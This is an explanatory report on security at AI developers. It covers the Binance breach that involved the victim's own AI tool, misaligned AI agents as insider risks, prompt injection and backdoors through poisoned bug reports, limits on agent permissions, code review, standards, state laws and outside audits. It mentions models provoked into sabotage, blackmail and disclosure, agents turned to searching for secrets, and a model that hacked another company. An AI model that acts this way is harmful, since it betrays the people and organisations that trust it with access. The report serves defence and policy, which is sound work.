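On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. The breach began in June, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). It grew through September and October, until the attackers had access to the systems of developers who worked on Binance's wallets.

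Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the attackers used the AI tool on October 20 "as part of reaching" two more engineers' computers. That wording leaves open whether the tool ran code on those computers, found a password or only helped locate them. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal argues that the only new element was the victim's own AI, not any AI the attackers may have had. The rest, he says, was a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

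Segal also calls it the first large incident in which a victim's AI tools appear in the public record. That may be true of large incidents, but the technique is older. Malware in the 2025 attack on the build tool Nx tried to make coding agents on victims' machines search for secrets.

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, drew a different lesson. "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," he said, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). He may be right in general. In a case that Google published in September, an intruder used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass credential theft in under six hours. But Zhao's remark is not evidence about this attack. Segal says that none of the other steps required a model, which fits Binance's description.

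Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. Those steps remove the attackers' access, but to prevent a repeat, Binance would also have to limit what its AI tool can do for anyone who takes over an engineer's account.

### AI models in insider-risk programmes

An AI agent that has legitimate access and does harm looks much like an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a June policy memo addressed to the American government and its contractors, proposes treating it as one. Most of the team works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In the memo's summary of existing official definitions, an insider both has authorised access to information, systems, people or other important resources and takes actions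 that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

This definition doesn't require malice, so it covers an agent that follows a hidden instruction or deletes the wrong folder by mistake. It also covers misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. Pistillo and colleagues list sabotage, blackmail and unauthorised disclosure among the behaviours that researchers have provoked in experiments. They acknowledge that such results don't necessarily predict what models do in ordinary use.

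Most official insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not apply to a model. The memo recommends testing each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and blocking harmful actions, and adding controls that would prevent damage even if testing and monitoring failed. It also asks agencies to define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access and how to withdraw that access.

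These are sensible measures for an AI company too, but Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the one human insiders pose. Four of the 4,000 employees in the earlier example were malicious, each for their own reasons. If the company instead ran 4,000 sessions of one model, they would all share the same weights. A flaw or planted trigger in those weights could affect every session on the same day, and replacing one session with another would not help. Text in a file, such as a bug report, can also change an agent's behaviour, but it seldom turns an employee against the company.

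Many of the tools for managing people have no equivalent for a model, which has no debts or relatives to check and can't be imprisoned. Behaviour analytics would also need new baselines, because an agent may open thirty repositories in a minute during normal work.

In other ways, models are easier to manage than people. An employer can run a model through the same situation a thousand times to see how often it steals, which isn't possible with a person. The employer can also record everything the agent reads and does without invading a worker's privacy, although the logs may contain other people's messages. It can stop the agent immediately, without a disciplinary hearing. Screening could therefore work better for models than for people, as long as the tests resemble the real work.

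### Limiting what an agent can do

A company should give each agent its own identity instead of letting it use the developer's. The logs then show whether the agent or the developer acted, and the company can cut off the agent without locking out the developer. A separate identity doesn't help if it has too much access. The agents at LiteLLM, for example, had the owner's GitHub token, which the October attacker stole.

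Separate identities also create a gap in two-person review. If an engineer tells an agent to make a change and then approves it, the server records two accounts, an author and a reviewer, but only one person was involved. Anyone who takes over that engineer's laptop could write and approve malicious code alone. The rule should require approval from someone other than the person who started the agent.

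An agent's permissions should cover only what its task requires and expire when the task ends. A company can apply just-in-time access more strictly to agents than to people, because an agent can request access ten times a day without the annoyance this would cause a person. An agent that is fixing a data-loading bug might get one hour of read access to one repository and permission to write to one temporary branch. One recommendation is to separate permission to look something up from permission to change it, and permission to draft a message from permission to send it.

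An injection can steal secrets only if the agent can read private material, takes in text from strangers and has a way to send data out. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents theft but not necessarily tampering, which requires only that the agent reads the attacker's text and has permission to change something. An agent with no internet connection can still add a backdoor if it reads a poisoned bug report and can edit the code.

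An isolated workspace enforces such limits outside the model, so they hold even when an injection succeeds. Segal advises running strangers' code on a disposable virtual machine, which he says "removes the entire attack". That is nearly true of a coding test in a fake interview, which needs none of the employer's files. But a coding agent needs the real code to be useful, so its workspace always contains something worth stealing, and the company must also restrict its network connection. Anthropic found that confining Claude Code in this way also helped developers, reducing its requests for approval by 84 percent in the company's own use.

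### Whether review keeps up

Human review is supposed to catch what gets past the other controls. Suppose that in 2024 an engineer wrote 100 lines a day, and a colleague needed 15 minutes to review them. At 45 times the volume, equally careful review would take more than 11 hours a day. Nobody reviews code for that long, so reviewers read faster, machines do part of the reading, or some code goes unread.

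The direct evidence is thin, but it points to a shortage of reviewers. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in 2025 that teams with high AI use merged 98 percent more changes, while review time rose by 91 percent. The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the delay, and it dates from before agents wrote most of the code anywhere. When Anthropic released an automated reviewer in March 2026, it said that 54 percent of its own proposed changes received substantive comments with the tool, up from 16 percent before. Some of the changes that had received no such comments were presumably fine, but the increase suggests that human reviewers had been missing a lot.

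Skipping review of AI-written code would be risky. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, describes a study in which two AI models wrote patches for software vulnerabilities. Only 26 percent of the patches were complete fixes. Another 20 percent fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved, and 49 percent did not fix it. More than 4 percent added a new vulnerability. Each attempt cost less than $3, including a round of validation, but a skilled engineer still has to spend time finding the good patches.

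Automated reviewers can handle far more code than people can and are good at spotting ordinary mistakes, but they are weaker safeguards against deliberate tampering. A reviewer built on the same model as the author may miss the same problems, and it reads the same files, including any hidden instructions in them. Automated review can supplement a second person's approval but should not replace it for sensitive code.

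A company can use its reviewers better by deciding which changes most need human review. Suppose agents propose 2,000 changes a day and people can read 200 properly. If reviewers choose at random, a malicious change has a 90 percent chance of going unread. If only 40 of the changes affect reward functions, data filters, release pipelines or access rules, reviewers can read all 40 and still sample 160 of the rest. Any attempt to alter a reward function then has to get past a person. Reviewers should also read every change to the agents' own settings and standing instructions, because those changes can affect everything the agents write afterwards.

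## What do standards and laws require, and what do AI companies do?

The law requires few of the measures described so far. The binding rules for AI companies contain little detail on security and mostly concern model weights. Most of the detailed advice about code, laptops and training data is voluntary.

### Voluntary standards

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed American guidance on developing AI securely. NIST publishes it as SP 800-218A, a supplement to its general framework for secure software. Companies may adapt the advice or leave out parts that don't suit them. President Biden commissioned the document in his 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* web page, updated in April 2026, still lists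 the supplement as final.

The guidance is strongest on code and data. Booth and colleagues give high priority to storing source code, configurations, weights and reward models so that only the people and programs that need them have access. They recommend keeping reward models separate from the AI models and the data, and suggest that companies consider preventing all human access to weights. They also recommend that companies check data for poisoning and tampering before training, and record which data has no known origin. They give medium priority to hardening laptops, repeating the general framework's advice without adding anything specific to AI. They recommend security training for staff but not background checks.

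NIST's control overlays could fill that last gap. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue that American federal agencies have to follow, which includes personnel controls such as screening. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five overlays, one of them for AI developers. When the page was last updated, on October 20, 2026, it had only a concept paper from 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January. That update mainly announced the project's new name, which follows a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents.

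The European standards body ETSI has finished a standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). National bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It has 13 principles, which in an earlier version expanded to 72 trackable ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. It grew out of a British government code of January 2025. Under that code, developers keep an inventory of their assets, separate development from other systems, and record where and when they collected public training data. None of the standard's 13 principles is specifically about vetting staff or securing laptops.

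In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on AI data security. It recommends hashes to detect changes, digital signatures on each new version of a dataset, and an append-only record of where data came from. The guidance is the best of these documents on data integrity, but it isn't meant to cover staff or source code.

### Binding rules

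The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with "an adequate level of cybersecurity" (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a code of practice, describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still meet the legal duty and show the Commission how they do so.

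Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Dutch nonprofit ALLAI (2025) explains that the appropriate measures depend on this goal. An earlier draft used the third of RAND's security levels as a minimum, but the final text gives companies more discretion. It lists measures, including background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased weights, detection software on devices, and checks for tampering with training data, but a company may replace any of these with another that achieves the same objective.

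The main American laws come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. They must also follow the framework, and it is illegal for them to make materially false statements about doing so.

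New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's model but gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

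### The documents compared

| Document | Personnel checks | Code | Laptops and other endpoints | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A | Training only | Minimum access to code, configurations and reward models | General hardening, medium priority | Checks for poisoning; monitoring for changes |
| NIST overlays | Not yet drafted for developers | Not yet drafted for developers | Not yet drafted for developers | Not yet drafted for developers |
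| ETSI EN 304 223 | Training only | Asset tracking, separate development environments | No principle of their own | Access limits; records of sources |
| Joint data guidance, 2025 | None | None | None specific to laptops | Hashes, signatures, append-only records |
| EU code of practice | Background checks for people who might access unreleased weights | Review of software that can access those weights | Detection software; rules for USB devices | Checks for tampering |
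| State laws | No specific check | No specific measure | No specific measure | No specific measure |
| White House accord, 2026 | None | None | None | None |

| Document | Binding? | Whom it covers | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A | No | Producers and buyers of generative AI | The company itself |
| NIST overlays | No, and unfinished | Proposed for AI developers and users | Not settled |
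| ETSI EN 304 223 | Only if a law or contract requires it | AI developers and operators, but not purely academic research | The company or an assessor |
| Joint data guidance, 2025 | No | Organisations that develop or use AI | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but helps to meet a binding duty | Providers of the most capable models | The Commission's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Mainly the largest frontier developers | The attorney general can sue; no routine audit |
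| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The largest frontier developers | A state office; the attorney general can sue |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| White House accord, 2026 | No | Six companies | Internal teams, an outside auditor and a board committee |

The biggest gap in the binding rules is that they protect weights much better than anything else a thief might want. A stolen training recipe can be worth as much as a stolen model, but California's SB 53 doesn't mention recipes or source code. Under that law, even the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. On the facts known so far, OpenAI would not have had to report the repository credentials stolen through TanStack or the recorder in its conference room as critical safety incidents.

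Of these documents, only the EU code calls for background checks. This is an advance, although employment law limits what a European company may look up. The code also exempts models that are less capable than one anybody can download, since stealing them would give an attacker little. The exemption makes sense for theft but not for tampering, because a backdoor can also harm the users of a less capable model.

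### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Under it, companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

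The accord covers what models do rather than the security of the people and machines that build them. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's first layer, which covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The quoted terms don't mention staff vetting, source code or laptops. An auditor could therefore find that a company meets the accord even if its engineers share passwords.

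Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the companies announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the accord "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start.

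In July 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House that included insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights, FedScoop reported. An executive order of June 2, 2026 also deals with security, but it mainly concerns finding and fixing software flaws. It encourages developers to give the government early access to models and rules out any licensing regime, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) adds that one of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from adversaries.

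### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that ties stronger security to more capable models. The frameworks describe goals in more detail than daily practice, so the table also draws on the companies' other security publications from 2024 to 2026.

| Company | Insiders | Devices | Code | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
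| Anthropic | Two people must authorise access to weights | Only approved programs run on staff devices | Stricter control of changes | Security certificates for commercial products; reviews of weight security |
| OpenAI | Minimum access, with regular review of access logs | Multifactor sign-in and checks on each device | Several people approve changes to critical infrastructure | Security certificates for commercial products; reviews of weight security |
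| Google DeepMind | Google-wide background checks where the law allows | Google-wide hardware security keys | Automatic check that someone reviewed a program before it runs | Security certificates for Google's cloud services |

A certificate such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 means that an outside firm has examined part of the company's security. Customers asked for these certificates, so they mostly cover the systems that hold customers' data. An outsider can't assume they extend to the research cluster or a researcher's notebook. The reviews of weight security, which the Financial Times described, placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third level. Neither the certificates nor the press accounts of the reviews show how often a company catches a dishonest employee.

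The companies' own documents show some of the limits of their protections. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it said they did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. In February 2026 it added a plan to keep central records of critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 recommends RAND's second security level for most of the dangerous capabilities it covers and the fourth for a model that could fully automate AI research, but says little about laptops or staff. The company-wide rules in the table come from Google, where Linwei Ding's first uploads went unnoticed for about a year and a half.

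*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's third draft with what leading AI companies say they do. This can show which of the draft's measures a company has not promised to take, but not whether the company keeps the promises it has made.

### The warnings at OpenAI

Employees can often tell that a company is breaking a promise long before outsiders can. In November 2026, Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that some OpenAI employees had raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They took these concerns to top executives and the board, according to five people familiar with the matter. They argued that weak controls made it fairly easy for outsiders, even foreign governments, to learn secrets about the company's technology, and cited the shared code repository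 as one example. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

The company has since begun to change course, according to two of Reuters' sources. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, took charge of securing its internal systems. One source said that in August he reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. If so, the decision wasn't a reaction to the recorder, which staff found on September 30. Giving up that much product work suggests that management had come to take the problem seriously and that a lot of security work had piled up.

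OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions "show that programme doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively". The case can support her claim, because staff found the recorder, but it can also support the company's critics, because prosecutors say Alfozan's computer held recordings from throughout September.

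The former employees' account also has limits, because the sources are anonymous, people who leave a company may remember its faults best, and some of the warnings are four years old. But five people gave Reuters similar accounts, and Duball cites a separate New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before one of its AI systems hacked Hugging Face.

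### Having a control and showing that it works

In May 2026 OpenAI had a rule that blocked newly published packages, but it hadn't yet applied the rule to the two laptops that the TanStack malware reached. When a company says it has a control, it may mean that it has written a policy, that it has installed the control on most machines, or that the control has withstood an attack. Only withstanding an attack is good evidence that the control works.

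Auditors make part of this distinction. A SOC 2 report of type 1 covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given day. A type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period of months, which the auditor usually tests on samples. Samples can easily miss the gaps that matter here. Suppose a company has 3,000 laptops and the package rule is missing from 30 of them, or 1 percent. If an auditor inspects 25 laptops at random, the chance that all 25 have the rule is

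0.99^25 = 0.78, or 78 percent.

If 30 of a company's 3,000 laptops didn't block newly published packages, an auditor would have to inspect about 300 laptops to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of them. Management software can check all 3,000 in minutes, but it misses any laptop the company doesn't know about. The better test is to publish a harmless new package, try to install it on a random selection of machines, and see which installs succeed.

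Booth and colleagues advise companies to have their tools produce evidence as the tools run, such as signed records of where a training dataset came from and whether anyone has changed it. They also want companies to document the parts of a model that secure development practices don't cover. This documentation may be more useful to an auditor than the evidence from the tools, since it shows where to start looking.

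A statement after an incident is weaker evidence. In *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, Sharma argues that OpenAI's account of the TanStack attack is a reasonable starting point for its business customers, but that each customer still has to establish what happened in its own systems. A company's claim to have found "no evidence" is also much weaker if the company didn't keep complete logs.

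### Secrecy and outside audit

Companies have good reasons to keep some of their defences secret. If a company publishes how many copied files trigger an alert, a thief can stay below that number. Decoy documents and canary traps stop working once people can recognise them. An attacker who knows which detection product a company uses can buy a copy and practise evading it. California's law lets a company remove details from its published framework to protect its security, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

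Secrecy works worst against insiders, because an engineer soon learns which uploads the company blocks and which rooms have cameras. Secrecy also hides bad security. If OpenAI's employees were right, outsiders could not tell for years that the company's controls fell short of its public statements, so neither customers nor regulators could press it to improve.

Most reasons for keeping security details secret don't rule out a confidential audit, because the auditor can see the details without publishing them. The company can then publish who did the audit, which systems it covered and left out, whether the auditors tried to break in, and how many serious problems were still unfixed three months later. An attacker would learn very little from this. Anthropic's May 2025 policy already called for independent red-team testing and for sampling to check that controls work as designed. In its April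 2025 framework, OpenAI promises regular third-party audits, with public summaries where the company considers them "appropriate".

Audits bring their own risks. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again. Auditors also become targets for attackers, because they hold a list of the company's weaknesses. The outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview allegedly used the credentials of a contractor hired to evaluate Anthropic's models. Regulators can reduce the conflict of interest by setting rules on independence and limiting how long one firm may audit the same company. Auditors can reduce the security risk by working on the company's own machines and taking no files away.

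An audit against a company's own framework is easy to pass if the framework is vague. An audit under Illinois's law will be much more useful if it tests specific measures, such as those in the EU code, and includes the laptops and repositories that provide a route to the weights. Overall, the case for outside audits seems stronger than the case against, provided that the details stay confidential. Companies have had years to show that their own assurances are enough, and the accounts from OpenAI suggest that they sometimes aren't.

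### Where a small developer can start

Most of these laws don't apply to a company with ten employees, and it can't afford most of what the large companies promise. A joint statement by the Five Eyes cyber agencies, published by the NSA, advises leaders to get the basics right instead of collecting tools. A small AI developer can cover most of the basics by changing settings in services it already pays for.

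A company can take the following steps without a security team. The first is to protect the accounts that give access to everything else, usually email, the code repository and the cloud provider. Everyone should sign in to them with a hardware key, and the company should delete old tokens and the accounts of people who have left. On the same day, it can set a seven-day cool-down for packages, switch off install scripts and require a second person's approval for changes to the main branch.

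Over the next month, the company can put its laptops under a management service that enforces encryption and updates. Detection software is worth buying if an outside firm watches the alerts, because a company of ten won't have anyone reading them overnight. Booth and colleagues give laptop hardening only medium priority, but a small developer should probably rank it higher, since a single laptop may hold credentials for all the company's systems. Training data needs one automated account with permission to change it, read-only access for everyone else, a signed list of hashes, and a backup that nobody can delete with the usual passwords.

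Three simple vetting steps would stop many false applicants: a video call with a former manager whom the company found independently, an in-person identity check, and a laptop handed over by a colleague. Behaviour analytics, canary traps and formal compartments can wait because they need staff to run them. Analytics also need enough employees to show what normal behaviour looks like.

The company should then test itself. Twice a year, it can pick one engineer, assume a thief has copied every secret on that person's laptop, and time how long it takes to replace them all. Grafana Labs and LiteLLM each missed a secret that needed replacing. With ten people the exercise takes an afternoon, and the first attempt will almost certainly reveal a token everyone had forgotten.
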